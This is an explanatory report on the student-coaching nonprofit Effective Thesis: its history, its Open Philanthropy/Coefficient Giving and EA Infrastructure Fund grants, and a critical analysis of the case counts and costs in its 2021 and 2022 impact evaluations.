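# Open Philanthropy's Funding of Effective Thesis

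## What Effective Thesis does and how its coaching works

Effective Thesis is a small nonprofit that helps university students choose thesis topics and plan research careers. The topics are in AI safety, biosecurity, global health, animal welfare and other fields where its staff think more research would do a great deal of good. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, supports it through Effective Giving & Careers, a fund for groups that help people do more good with their donations and careers. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) names Effective Thesis as one of two programmes for research students that the fund was supporting in March 2026, alongside a fellowship for PhD students in economics.

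According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, it also turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can pay into (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

### From a list of topics to a coach

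David Janků founded Effective Thesis in June 2017 within the Czech Effective Altruism Association. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to help others. Jan Kulveit, also of the association, had suggested the idea. Most European universities require a dissertation, students put hundreds of hours into it, and a supervisor and a committee check the result, yet many students struggle to find a subject. Janků and Kulveit hoped to offer them questions from EA research organisations. The first version of the project was a website listing topics, which students could filter by discipline and interest. The organisations that supplied the topics agreed to advise the students who took them up.

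After almost a year and about 1,500 hours of work, twelve students were writing on topics from the list. None of them had come through search advertising, for which Google donated up to $10,000 a month. The list itself was a bigger problem. Some of the leading research organisations had little time to write topics, so the selection depended heavily on who had answered the request. Wild animal suffering took up a large share because one organisation in that field was unusually cooperative. Many topics were too big for a master's thesis or even a doctorate, and many would have made it hard for a student to find a supervisor. Janků and Kulveit also came to doubt that students should choose topics unaided, since they have usually never written a dissertation and don't know the research landscape. In 2018 they switched to what they called Thesis Topic Coaching, in which someone who knew the field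 better would talk to each student and suggest topics that suited their degree, circumstances and likely supervisor.

One commenter on Janků and Kulveit's post disagreed that the list was a mistake. The commenter, who had supervised undergraduate economics dissertations at Essex and Exeter, reported that a list of topics had seemed to work well there, and added that EA organisations often have more questions and data than they can handle. Effective Thesis has gone back to ready-made questions twice, which gives the objection some support.

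### One student's way through coaching

Lena, a hypothetical master's student of economics in Vienna, has to start her thesis in October 2022. She has a vague interest in pandemics but no research question.

Lena would have applied in about April. Effective Thesis told students to apply roughly six months before starting a thesis or submitting PhD applications, because their circumstances might change if they came much earlier and they might already have committed to a question if they came much later. It also suggested that they first read its recommended research directions and find at least one that interested them. Staff then reviewed the application and decided whether to offer support, looking for people ready to put extra effort into working out how their research could improve the world.

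Once Effective Thesis had accepted Lena, it would have looked for a coach who suited her. It described its coaching team in late 2021 as two heads of coaching and three volunteers. In the first years of the service, the coaches were volunteer researchers who usually gave each student a single call of about an hour. By late 2021, the coach was a generalist who held the first conversation, and the researchers had become "experts" whom a student might meet afterwards.

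In the call, the coach's job was to help Lena work out which problem suited her best and how an economist could study it. They might have moved from pandemics in general to how governments should pay for vaccine factories that they hope never to use. That is an economic question and, with the right data, small enough for a master's thesis. If the topic fell within one of the recommended directions, Effective Thesis tried to connect her with outside researchers or organisations working on the same problem. Depending on the expert, she might get comments on a proposal, one conversation, or mentoring throughout the writing.

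She still needed a supervisor, whom she had to contact herself. Effective Thesis kept a database of academics it thought would supervise such work well, and it advised students on how to approach them, but it didn't make introductions. It also didn't help with writing the thesis. It gave her access to a community of other students and offered to help her publish once she had finished, and all of its help was free.

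Effective Thesis' *Impact Evaluation* (2021) describes two feedback forms, one sent the month after a student's submission or graduation deadline and the other twelve months after it. Staff asked students what they had changed about their research focus and how likely they would have been to change it if Effective Thesis did not exist. If Lena had submitted in June 2023, she would have received the second form in June 2024, more than two years after she applied.

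### The theory of change

The 2021 evaluation describes Effective Thesis's theory of change, the steps by which it expected its activities to produce the result it wanted. It would reach students who were going to become researchers anyway, influence their choice of thesis topic, and through the topic influence the rest of their careers. Effective Thesis stated explicitly that the individual thesis was not its ultimate goal. It mainly wanted to redirect people already on their way into research, probably mostly at universities, rather than add researchers. It thought this method could grow because universities have far more posts than EA organisations.

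The coaching has worked if Lena spends thirty years as an academic economist working on pandemic preparedness when she would otherwise have studied house prices, and it has mostly failed if she writes an excellent thesis on vaccine factories and then joins a bank.

A great deal therefore hangs on whether researchers stay near their first topic. The evaluation cites one study for this, Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*. They took papers that the American Physical Society's journals published between 1976 and 2009 and picked out the 14,715 scientists with at least sixteen papers each. The journals label papers with codes from a standard classification of physics, which has 67 main topics. For each scientist, Jia and colleagues converted the first eight papers into a set of 67 weights, recording how much of the work fell under each topic.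 They did the same for the last eight and calculated the change of interest, J:

J = 1 − (g_i · g_f) / (‖g_i‖ ‖g_f‖)

Here g_i is the early set of weights, g_f is the late set, and the fraction measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The score is 0 if the topics and their proportions stay the same, and 1 if none of the early topics remain. A physicist who first splits their work evenly between two topics, and later between one of those and a new one, scores 0.5.

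The share of scientists fell exponentially as J rose. Most had changed little, and a very small number had changed fields completely. The pattern held when Jia and colleagues used six or ten papers at each end, and when they compared only scientists who published at similar rates.

This is good evidence that physicists who keep publishing tend to stay near their first topics, but much weaker evidence that coaching a student into a thesis topic affects their later research. The sample includes only people who stayed in physics long enough to publish sixteen papers, and it starts with their published work, which usually comes after a bachelor's or master's thesis. More seriously, nobody in the study pushed anyone towards a topic. A physicist may stay with superconductivity because she liked it before she began writing about it, or because it suits her training and laboratory. Coaching may not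 change those reasons, so a student who switches subjects on a coach's advice could drift back to the old one.

Two further details complicate the inference. Jia and colleagues found that scientists were more likely to return to subjects they had studied recently than to those from long ago, and tended not to return to their original subjects once they had moved on. Large changes became rarer when the researchers shuffled the order of each scientist's papers, so real careers contain more drift than a random ordering of the same papers would. Also, 67 topics is a coarse division of physics. The moves Effective Thesis hopes for are often within a discipline, like Lena's from house prices to pandemics, and a similarly coarse measure might barely register them. Researchers could therefore score low even if they made such moves in mid-career, without a coach at the start.

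Effective Thesis's advice put less weight on early topic choice than its theory of change did. It told undergraduates and master's students who wanted research careers to prioritise research skills and a great supervisor over a pressing problem, because they could probably change focus later, when they chose a PhD topic. It warned PhD students that a topic might lock them in, and that this was more likely in economics, psychology and engineering than in philosophy or the life sciences, though it based this on experience and offered no data. By that advice, Lena could probably still change focus after her master's thesis, but a doctorate in economics might lock her in. The theory of change is most believable for PhD topics, and for master's theses to the extent that they lead to a PhD topic.

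### Services and directors since 2021

Besides the supervisor database, Effective Thesis launched several services around its coaching between 2021 and early 2022: a database of PhD funding, an online community, a service that sent students opportunities such as internships, jobs and conferences, and an Exceptional Research Award for theses in its priority areas. The award's criteria were how well a student had chosen the question and carried out the work, so a careful study with a negative result could win.

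Janků stepped down as director after six years, and Joel Christoph took over when Effective Thesis was running short of money. It had employed the equivalent of 5.5 full-time staff until mid-2023, but Christoph wrote that funding constraints had cut this to 1.75. The remaining services cost less to run. They were the existing guides to research areas, a Slack community, and new databases of research questions sorted by discipline and cause. The databases were similar to the organisation's 2017 list. Much of the animal welfare work moved to Vegan Thesis, a separate organisation Effective Thesis had helped to found.

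Christoph also wrote that Effective Thesis had coached over 2,000 students one to one, which is almost certainly too high. Effective Thesis' later page *Our Mission* gives 2,000 as the total number of students supported across all services, with more than 500 coached one to one. The lower number is also more consistent with the 2021 evaluation, which counted only about 500 applications in the project's first four years.

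Christoph later handed over to Hana McMahon-Cole. Christine PX Tan is now executive director, and Janků is on the board. In 2025 Effective Thesis opened a four-week fellowship for students still choosing between topics and a three-month one for students ready to start on a project. By 2026 an eight-week course, the Accelerator, filled the role of the shorter fellowship. According to Effective Thesis, participants spend three to eight hours a week on modules and worksheets, meet weekly as a group, and finish with a thesis proposal and a career plan. Staff lead some groups online. "Campus Directors", often students or recent graduates trained by the staff, lead other groups, typically of four to six people and sometimes in person.

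The longer fellowship continues as the Fellowship. Applicants choose a research question proposed by a partner organisation or researcher, complete a test task, talk to the staff and then have a final interview with the mentor. The work takes eight to ten hours a week for two or three months and is usually unpaid. Projects that Effective Thesis lists include brain recordings of farmed shrimp after stunning and estimates of what it would cost each country to expand its cropland, as well as many on AI. Outside organisations also supplied the questions in 2017, but staff now vet the projects first and a mentor works with the student throughout.

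Today, Lena would probably be in the Accelerator, since she had a vague interest and no question. The closest equivalent to her 2022 coaching is one-to-one advising. Effective Thesis' *1:1 Advising* promises a match with an adviser in two to three weeks, generally for one video call, with regular check-ins if both sides want them and introductions to experts where useful. Advisers now also comment on research design and writing, and recent graduates can get career advice.

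"Research coaching" fairly describes the core of Effective Thesis's work from 2018 until the cuts of 2023. In 2026 it describes one of four services, alongside the Accelerator, the Fellowship and volunteer internships with the organisation's own team. The staff list also reflects this change. It includes a programme lead for the Accelerator and a head of operations who runs fellowship applications, but nobody with the title of head of coaching, which two people held in 2021.

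The purpose has also widened from steering future academics to helping students start several kinds of careers. Coefficient Giving describes its research-student grants as helping students find thesis topics, reach mentors and build "career capital toward applied research roles in our priority areas". Career capital means the skills, contacts and credentials that make someone employable. Whether students stay with their first topics matters less for this purpose. If a thesis on vaccine factories helps Lena get a job at a health ministry, it has served the purpose even if she never publishes on the subject again.

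## The Open Philanthropy grant and the funding before it

Coefficient Giving was supporting Effective Thesis by 16 March 2026, but web searches turn up no amount, award date or duration. In a post, Coefficient Giving listed Effective Thesis among the fund's highlights of 2025, but didn't say whether it had made one grant or several. The only purpose it stated was a general one for both of its research-student programmes.

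Open Philanthropy has published amounts for similar grants. Its database lists a 2025 grant of $251,110 in general support for High Impact Professionals, a careers group for mid-career professionals. Open Philanthropy also published a grant of $321,338 to High Impact Medicine, which advises doctors and medical students. Search engines may have missed an entry for Effective Thesis, but without one, any figure for its grant would be a guess.

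The grant was probably awarded in 2025, because Coefficient Giving wrote under the heading for that year that it "began supporting research-focused students". Earlier documents are consistent with this date but don't prove it. Effective Thesis' *About us* lists the EA Infrastructure Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and some smaller donors as its funders, and doesn't mention Open Philanthropy. The page still names Joel Christoph as director, so the text probably dates from before he left in August 2024. *Updates on Open Philanthropy’s Effective Giving & Careers program* (Basnak and Snowden, 2025) named three careers grantees in March 2025, and Effective Thesis wasn't one of them. This is weak evidence, because the update also left out a fellowship for economics students that Open Philanthropy had backed the month before. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025,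 so a grant awarded after that would not have been an Open Philanthropy grant.

That fellowship is the closest comparison. According to Good Ventures' *Dartmouth — Economics Ph.D. Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy recommended $134,200 to Dartmouth in February 2025 for a one-year pilot to offer early-stage PhD students mentorship, financial support and a network. Paul Niehaus and Heidi Williams led the pilot and also lead the Fulcrum Project, the other research-student programme in the March 2026 post, so the fellowship and the project are almost certainly the same scheme. The Dartmouth sum is a poor guide to what Effective Thesis received, because the fellowship gives money to doctoral students in economics, while Effective Thesis mostly advises students at every level and in many disciplines.

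Effective Thesis must also have received its first support outside an open call. The fund's 2025 request for proposals was for groups that raise donations, and its first request for careers groups was still taking applications when the March 2026 post appeared.

### A fund that began in global health

Open Philanthropy launched Effective Giving & Careers in July 2022 as Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing). It was the counterpart of a separate programme that built up the field working on global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics and advanced AI. Basnak and Snowden wrote that it aimed to help people use their careers and donations to improve the lives of humans and animals. Its budget was $10 million a year, with extra money for 2025.

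By March 2025 the programme had recommended 37 grants worth $28 million. About 71% of the money went to groups that raise funds for effective charities, and only 13%, or about $3.5 million, to groups that help people with their careers. Basnak and Snowden explained that, compared with work on catastrophic risks, global health was limited more by money than by people. But the three careers groups they funded had impressed them, and they were considering spending more on such work. They had little money for new groups, because they expected renewals to take about 65% of the budget through 2028, leaving an average of $3.5 million a year for new projects of every kind. By 2026, top-ups and unspent money had given the fund nearly three times as much as in earlier years.

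So the support for Effective Thesis is poor evidence that the funder's AI safety staff thought highly of its work. Open Philanthropy used its AI budget to fund another careers programme, Training for Good's fellowship in European technology policy, and listed the $461,069 under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Coefficient Giving's *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026) likewise associates careers in biosecurity and AI risk with another of its funds, the GCR Opportunities Fund.

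The money can still help students of AI. The same fund supports High Impact Medicine, which steers some doctors towards biosecurity, and in 2026 the fund included global catastrophic risks among the causes its careers grants could serve. Effective Thesis also offers many projects on AI. The fund most likely chose Effective Thesis as a general careers organisation whose students work on several of the funder's priorities. Coefficient Giving has not said how much weight it gave to each priority.

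### How the fund judges careers grants

To evaluate groups that raise donations, the fund's staff start with the money a group raised. They reduce that amount if the recipient charities are less effective than GiveWell's top charities, and they also subtract for donors who would probably have given to high-impact charities anyway. They then compare the result with what the group cost. In 2025, the adjusted total for the whole fundraising portfolio was about five to six times its cost.

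Careers have no such common unit. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes two measures the fund used that year. For a group of advising and fellowship programmes, staff estimated how many high-impact career transitions each could bring about per unit of budget, and compared the answer with the fund's minimum standard. They also modelled a social return on investment, the value in dollars of the good that each dollar of a grant would do. They combined the estimates for about 85% of the grants into an average weighted by grant size:

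R = Σ(g_i × r_i) / Σ g_i

Here g_i is the size of a grant and r_i its modelled return per dollar. The result was about 5,500, which the fund called early and uncertain. It can't be compared with the five to six above, because one figure measures money raised for charities and the other the estimated worth of the benefits. A weighted average can also be much higher than the return on most of the money. Suppose the fund gave $900,000 to a programme that returns 1,000 per dollar and $100,000 to one that returns 50,000. The average is 5,900, although nine-tenths of the money returns only 1,000.

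Neither measure suits a thesis programme very well. A doctor who leaves a hospital to run a health charity has clearly made a transition, but Lena, the economics student who took up vaccine factories, had not yet started a career. The fund would have to predict what she will be doing in ten years and what she would have done without help, then decide whether a job in a health ministry is worth more than a university post.

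Coefficient Giving has been open about this difficulty. Its March 2026 list of unsettled questions begins with how much to value different types of career shifts. The list also includes whether the fund is being drawn towards donations because they are easier to evaluate. In its article on three other careers grantees, Coefficient Giving wrote that the consequences of a career shift can take years to understand, but that such grants "may represent some of the highest-leverage grantmaking we do". The article's evidence is a handful of success stories, mostly of people who went on to found charities, which illustrate what a careers group can achieve but not how often it happens.

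The fund's assessment of Effective Thesis is private. Melanie Basnak, who leads the fund, wrote in a comment on the EA Forum version of the March 2026 post that Coefficient Giving doesn't publish its assessments of individual grantees, though she was happy to discuss them with prospective donors. She added that when the fund supports an organisation, even for less than its full budget, readers can assume that staff think it clears the bar at its full projected budget. She was answering a question about fundraising groups, but if the same holds for careers groups, staff thought Effective Thesis cleared the bar. Outsiders can't tell by what margin, or what share of its costs the fund covers.

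### The 2026 open call

Coefficient Giving invited proposals from careers organisations in spring 2026, with a deadline of 20 April, according to Northwestern University's *Coefficient Giving’s Effective Careers Program, Due Apr. 20, 2026*. Any project that contributed to effective career development could apply. The fund's staff had estimated a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications, and they received 474. They or colleagues in other programmes looked closely at 111 of the organisations. In August the fund announced 28 grants worth $13,075,301, up from the roughly $5 million it had first planned. It expected other Coefficient Giving funds to support up to 16 more.

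Effective Thesis isn't among the recipients that Coefficient Giving named. The list is openly partial and contains 22 organisations, but the post also mentions advising and fellowship programmes in six countries: Sweden, France, Israel, Norway, Estonia and Poland. If each country represents one grant, the total is exactly 28, which leaves no place for Effective Thesis. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and Effective Thesis could still have received one of the grants expected from other funds.

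The call wasn't especially suited to Effective Thesis anyway. The fund wanted to focus on people in low- and middle-income countries and on mid-career and senior professionals, since much of the existing help goes to students. It did make some grants for students, including one for a Johns Hopkins programme that places graduate students in internships at global health institutions.

Effective Thesis could still be funded if it missed out on this call, because Coefficient Giving's plans for 2026 treated larger and longer grants to existing grantees separately from open calls. No announcement of a renewal has turned up, and Effective Thesis's current website has a heading for current funding but gives no amounts or dates. Renewal matters more for a careers group than for a fundraising one. Basnak and Snowden wrote in 2025 that the programme was the largest funder of most of its grantees, that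 most would probably have to shrink or close without it, and that careers groups were unlikely to raise much outside effective altruism.

### Earlier grants

Most of the earlier money with a clear public record came from the EA Infrastructure Fund, a separate grantmaker that pools donations for projects meant to strengthen effective altruism. Secondhand lists of Effective Thesis's funding start with a 2018 award of unconfirmed size from EA Grants, a scheme that had closed by 2020. The Infrastructure Fund, then called the EA Meta Fund, followed with a grant in July 2019.

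The EA Infrastructure Fund (2020) later restated its reasons for the 2019 grant. Coaching a student usually took an experienced researcher only one to three hours, which was very little if it could influence years of research. Effective Thesis also had 44 coaches, with time for at least twice as many students as they were helping. This impressed the fund's managers, because finding good coaches with enough time seemed to them to be the biggest obstacle for many coaching projects.

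They nevertheless decided to withdraw. The $20,000 they gave in 2020 was an exit grant, enough to support David Janků, the only full-time manager, for six months while he handed the project to volunteers or found another funder. They still liked many aspects of Effective Thesis but suspected that a network of volunteers might run it better than one paid manager.

A year later the same fund gave Effective Thesis almost twelve times as much. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) reports a grant of $239,200, about 14% of the fund's total for that round. It was to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff for one year, covering management, content and coaching, plus some other costs. Michael Aird, the guest manager who evaluated the application, called the organisation's work and impact so far "decent but not amazing". He thought the need was real, the plans seemed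 pretty good and the record was reasonable for such a small budget. Whether he would recommend more money depended on what Effective Thesis did with this grant. The published explanation doesn't mention the earlier preference for volunteers, so it's unclear whether the managers had changed their minds about the model or a different manager saw it differently.

The record after that is less complete. A third-party list credits the EA Infrastructure Fund with a further $303,000 in 2022, but the fund's own published reports don't confirm it. *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023) covers only a selection of grants from that period and refers readers to a database for the rest, so Effective Thesis's absence from it is weak evidence against the grant. A grant of roughly that size is plausible, because the 2021 award paid for three staff for a year and Effective Thesis had nearly twice as many staff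 by mid-2023.

The EA Forum wiki's entry *Effective Thesis* also lists $15,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term survival, but does not give the year. The entry, last edited in July 2022, puts the total from EA Funds at "nearly $250,000". That is too low, since the confirmed grants from 2020 and 2021 alone total $259,200. Secondhand lists also mention Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, but give no confirmed amount.

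Open Philanthropy may have paid for some of this indirectly. It had given the EA Infrastructure Fund $500,000 by November 2021. *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, published by Open Philanthropy, also lists this grant. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $4,929,000 for the fund to pass on. No record connects either sum to Effective Thesis. Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have funded Effective Thesis directly as early as 2021, because Daniel and colleagues had adopted a tentative rule against funding organisations that already had Open Philanthropy grants and planned to renew them. If that rule still applies, support from Coefficient Giving could now make it harder for Effective Thesis to return to its old funder.

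By 2023 the Infrastructure Fund was short of money. Barnes and Zhang estimated that, if donations continued at the same rate, it would be unable to make about $3.5 million of worthwhile grants over the next six months. Its average award had fallen from about $43,000 in 2022 to about $25,000 in the first months of 2023, and it was approving 43% of the applications it considered in full, down from 51%. Another grant on the scale of 2021 would have used more than a tenth of what it awarded in those months. Effective Thesis began to run out of money and cut its staff during the same period. The shortage at its main known funder is a likely cause, though neither organisation makes the connection in its published account.

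Christoph was still seeking donations after he stepped down. In late 2024, he posted a comment on behalf of Effective Thesis, proposing to spend extra money on translating its main resources, reaching more students in low- and middle-income countries, and hiring more advisers.

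## What the evaluations of 2021 and 2022 found

Effective Thesis did both evaluations itself, several years before the Open Philanthropy support that probably began in 2025. The evaluations cover the coaching and smaller related services it offered at the time, much of which has since changed. A few students clearly made choices that they credited to Effective Thesis. The number of such students is much less certain, and the 2022 estimate that one year's work would produce 71 lasting cases is almost certainly too high.

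### The 2021 survey

About 500 people had applied to Effective Thesis by summer 2021, but only about 104 had reached the end of their degrees or theses and received a feedback form. Of those, 44 (42%) replied. About 15 respondents, or a third, said the main benefit was help choosing a topic, and at least eight of them put their chance of changing direction without Effective Thesis at 40% or lower. The other respondents mostly valued contacts, career advice or help with an idea they already had.

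Eight people is not many, but Effective Thesis never expected to change most students' plans. In its review of 2018–19, it rated each student on how good the change in their plans was and how much of that change the coaching had caused. The results suggested that a few students accounted for most of the impact. Staff have collected stories of such students ever since, calling them "best case studies" in 2021 and "high-impact cases" in 2022, and have used them as a proxy for the overall impact.

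The 2021 list had 36 cases, 11 of them new that year. Half of the people on it mentioned an effect on their thesis topic, 39% mentioned connections, 29% the direction of their research, and 22% internships or other opportunities. Fewer mentioned career plans (14%), their personal morality (8%) or a better introduction to effective altruism (6%). Staff had tracked long-term effects for only four cases.

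None of the 36 best cases was new to effective altruism, although about 26% of all applicants were. This is partly because 47% of newcomers dropped out before their first call, compared with 26% of applicants overall. But if best cases had been equally common among everyone who stayed for that call, about seven of the 36 would have been newcomers. Effective Thesis suggested that people need some commitment to the movement's principles before they will change the direction of a whole career. Staff also chose the cases partly by how important they thought the research topic was, which favours students who already shared their priorities.

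This complicates the case for coaching, because Effective Thesis had argued in its review of 2019 that people heavily involved in the movement could often get equally good advice from their own circles. If so, the best cases come disproportionately from the students who least needed a coach.

There was little evidence of lasting effects. Effective Thesis sent its twelve-month form to about 100 people, and 15 replied. Twelve of them answered a question about their career path, and four said more than half of the influence on their career change came from Effective Thesis. Staff said there was too little data to draw a conclusion.

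Staff were more confident about whether they were reaching future researchers. Among the best cases, 30% were still on track for a research career a year after their deadline, compared with 18% of all applicants, and Effective Thesis took this as a sign that its targeting was "somewhat effective". But staff didn't know the outcomes for 20% of the best cases and 55% of all applicants. Among people whose outcomes they knew, the shares were about 38% and 40%, so the best cases look better only because staff had kept better track of them.

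### From nine cases to 135

Effective Thesis' *Activities and Impact Evaluation [June 2021-June 2022]* covers a busier year, in which coaching applications rose from 174 to 294. Staff surveyed 549 people who had used its services and received 97 replies, about 18%. They also interviewed people and searched lists of prizewinners and fellows for names they knew. Michael Aird, who had assessed the 2021 grant application for the EA Infrastructure Fund, was one of three people who commented on the draft.

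The summary of the evaluation gives 16 new high-impact cases and an estimate of 134 short-term ones. The body gives 15 and 135, which fit the arithmetic better. Both give 71 lasting cases. Staff reached these estimates in four steps:

1. They started from the 11 new short-term cases, students whose plans had changed soon after they got help. Two had applied before June 2021, which left nine.
2. They multiplied by five, because only 21.6% of "engaged" users had returned the survey. For coaching, "engaged" meant that the student had met at least one expert. This step assumes that engaged students who stayed silent had benefited as often as those who replied.
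3. They multiplied by three, because only a third of the year's students had reached their thesis deadline. This assumes that the other two-thirds would produce cases at the same rate, and that none of them was already among the nine.
4. They multiplied by 53%, the share of earlier cases in which they could still see an effect at least 12 months later. This assumes that the new cases, including the ones nobody had observed, would last equally well.

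Multiplying 9 × 5 × 3 gives 135 short-term cases, and 135 × 0.53 ≈ 71. Rounding the response rate raises the estimate slightly, since the exact rate would have given about 126 short-term cases.

The third step has a more serious problem, because multiplying by three may count some students who had not finished their theses twice. Staff had sent the survey to everyone who used a service that year, including students who were still writing. Of the 72 coaching students who replied, only 32 had submitted their theses. One of the three students described in the evaluation was apparently still taking a master's degree. If some of the nine cases were also students who had not finished, the estimate includes double counting. Without the multiplication, it falls to 45 short-term cases and 24 lasting ones.

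The total is also implausibly high for the number of students. It would make 46% of the year's coaching applicants high-impact cases, although Effective Thesis assumed that most of its impact came from a small number of people. Only 24% of the students it coached had met an expert, so at most about 70 of the 294 applicants were "engaged" in the sense used for the response rate, and the estimated total is almost twice that.

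A smaller problem affects the 53%. Staff calculated it from 36 people, but a few of them had never been on the list of short-term cases and were added after a lasting effect was already visible. Of the 31 cases on that list, 15 (48%) had lasted. That rate would give 65 lasting cases.

Effective Thesis conceded that 135 was perhaps "still a bit inflated", because people it had helped were more likely to reply. Staff couldn't tell how much lower the number should be and left readers to judge, but they didn't think this undermined the overall picture.

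In 2021, Effective Thesis had treated non-respondents in nearly the opposite way. It wrote that the students who replied were probably more engaged and satisfied, that readers should not extrapolate from them to everyone, and that there was probably little impact among those who hadn't replied. Under that rule, staff would not have multiplied by five in 2022 and would have estimated 27 short-term cases and 14 lasting ones. They didn't explain the change. Even some of the best cases of 2021 had not answered the long-term form, so a missing reply doesn't always mean that the coaching failed, and the truth is probably somewhere between the two.

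### What a case cost

Effective Thesis spent about $160,000 in the year, and the cost of a case depends almost entirely on which of these adjustments one accepts.

| Method of counting | Cases | Cost per case | Lasting cases | Cost per lasting case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases observed | 15 | $10,700 | – | – |
| Adjusted only for unfinished theses | 27 | $5,900 | 14 | $11,400 |
| Adjusted only for non-response | 45 | $3,600 | 24 | $6,700 |
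| Adjusted for both, as Effective Thesis did | 135 | $1,200 | 71 | $2,250 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of nine, although they describe the same year and the same spending. A donor could rank Effective Thesis far above or far below another careers group, depending on which row they used. The full estimate also depends heavily on the staff's judgement. It would have fallen by 15 if they had accepted one fewer student as a high-impact case.

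The $10,700 is probably too high, because some of a year's spending goes to students who become cases only later. Lena, the economics student, would have applied in April 2022 and submitted in June 2023. Her coaching would have counted in the costs of 2021–22, but she would normally have become a case only a year later. Likewise, some of the cases found in 2022 came from students whom Effective Thesis had helped with earlier money. In an organisation that is growing quickly, the students still working on their theses outnumber the students from earlier, smaller years who have just become cases, so dividing one year's spending by that year's new cases overstates the cost per case.

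But the $160,000 leaves out the time of unpaid experts and volunteers, and salaries were low for the first three months. Effective Thesis expected to need $316,200 for the following year, mostly to keep the same services running. At that cost, even 71 lasting cases would come to about $4,450 each.

Staff called their cost of $2,250 per lasting case an upper bound because some people used the website without getting in touch. Karolina Sarek, for example, found Charity Science Health through the site and later co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. Counting such people would lower the cost, but $2,250 is an upper bound only if there were at least 71 lasting cases.

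Effective Thesis assumed each lasting case meant a couple of extra years of research on an important problem, and thought the value was probably at least ten times the cost. Even on a sceptical count, the cost of $11,400 per case is much less than most researchers earn in two years. So the coaching could be good value, provided the students would not have done the research anyway.

### Would the students have changed anyway?

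Effective Thesis relied mainly on the students' own answers to this question, and its staff knew early on that such answers were hard to interpret. In their notes on the interview questions, they recorded that one student would always rate the impact of his topic at nine out of ten, because he would already have switched if he knew of a better one. Another thought any thesis deserved one out of ten compared with everything else happening in the world. Staff decided to ask people to explain their numbers, which helps clarify how each person used the scale but doesn't make their guesses about what they would otherwise have done more reliable.

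In the comments on the 2018–19 review, Janků also acknowledged that students might have received equally good advice from a professor or a careers office but credited Effective Thesis because they heard it there first.

Effective Thesis's effect on the career of Koen Schoenmakers, one of the three students in the 2022 evaluation, was particularly hard to determine. He wrote his undergraduate philosophy thesis on a topic from a research agenda he found on the website, and later worked with a Stanford lab he had also found through the site. He thought Effective Thesis had probably helped him in the selection interviews, but he found the impact hard to judge because "I don't know which candidate I beat out". He went on to do biosecurity research at Stanford, then accepted a place at Harvard for a doctorate in moral psychology. If the other candidate would have done the Stanford work just as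 well, the benefit to biosecurity may have been close to zero, however useful the job was to Schoenmakers.

Staff also chose the cases themselves, though several of them compared the old and new lists to keep the standard consistent. In 2022 they put more effort into looking for people who had won awards or funding and asking whether Effective Thesis had influenced them. Because this search started from successful people, it was bound to find successes, which makes the rise from 11 new cases to 15 hard to interpret. The nine cases used in the scaling aren't affected, since they all came from the survey.

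Neither evaluation has a comparison group, though other coaching programmes have been evaluated with one. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes a trial in which InsideTrack, a company that coaches students, randomly assigned some students a coach for two semesters and others none. After 12 months, 66% of the coached students were still enrolled, compared with 61% of the others, according to the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research. Data on the coached students alone could not have shown that coaching accounted for about five percentage points of their enrolment rate.

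A similar trial would be hard for Effective Thesis. If 20% of applicants normally stayed on track for research and coaching raised this to 30%, the standard formula implies that a trial would need about 290 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would equal two years of applicants at the 2022 rate. Staff would have to refuse coaching to half of these students and then get nearly everyone in both groups to report back, although the 2022 survey had a response rate below 20%.

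### More help with careers than with topics

In 2022, coaching students said that Effective Thesis had helped them most by widening their network and giving them career advice. They reported less help with choosing a new topic or refining one. Effective Thesis called this surprising, since topic choice was an important part of the coaching and was supposed to be how it influenced whole careers.

Earlier, in 2018–19, a third of students most appreciated advice on a general research direction, a third career advice, and a third guidance on a topic they had thought of themselves. At the end of the 2019 review, Effective Thesis was unsure whether finding a topic was the main service students needed.

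Janků had usually given Effective Thesis less credit when a student mainly valued career advice than when the student took up a new research direction, because career advice was easier to find elsewhere. By that reasoning, the finding also implies that the help made less difference to the average student in 2022.

Topic choice remained more prominent among the 15 new high-impact cases. Eight students mentioned help with their topic or direction, eight mentioned internships, jobs or other research opportunities, and four mentioned funding. One student, who was already interested in AI alignment, estimated a 90% chance that they would not have found the same network elsewhere. Coaching most likely changed the research direction of a few people and gave most of the others useful introductions.

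Of the newer services, the newsletter of research opportunities had the best results. About half of the 47 subscribers who answered had used something it listed, and 67% of respondents said they had not heard about most of the opportunities elsewhere. Only two of 25 respondents found a supervisor or mentor through the supervisor database. Most respondents from the online community had made no new connections there.

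### Three ways it could do harm

One of the three risks Effective Thesis identified in its own work was poor advice, which could send a student into an unsuitable field for years. Staff asked outside experts to review the organization's guides, vetted the researchers students met, and kept in touch with advisers in each field. They had not yet asked students directly about harm, but planned to in the next evaluation.

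They also worried about crowding out similar projects. To avoid this, they talked to people who ran or were planning such programmes, and intended to publish a post on where new ones would be most useful. Organisers of several research fellowships used the supervisor database to find between 5% and 30% of their mentors, which is some evidence of cooperation.

The third risk was that careless or harmful research could damage the reputation of effective altruism. Staff avoided the movement's label, presented the research directions on their own merits, and treated contact with the community as optional. This probably made little difference to most users, since about 60% were already considerably engaged with the movement when they applied. Effective Thesis states on a more recent page that it was founded on the movement's principles.

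### Since 2022

Effective Thesis planned to repeat the evaluation every year. Its early 2023 advertisement for a new executive director listed an impact assessment every six months as part of the job. Within months, the organization had funding problems and cut staff, and web searches turn up no later evaluation. The Accelerator and the current Fellowship therefore have no published results comparable to those for the coaching.

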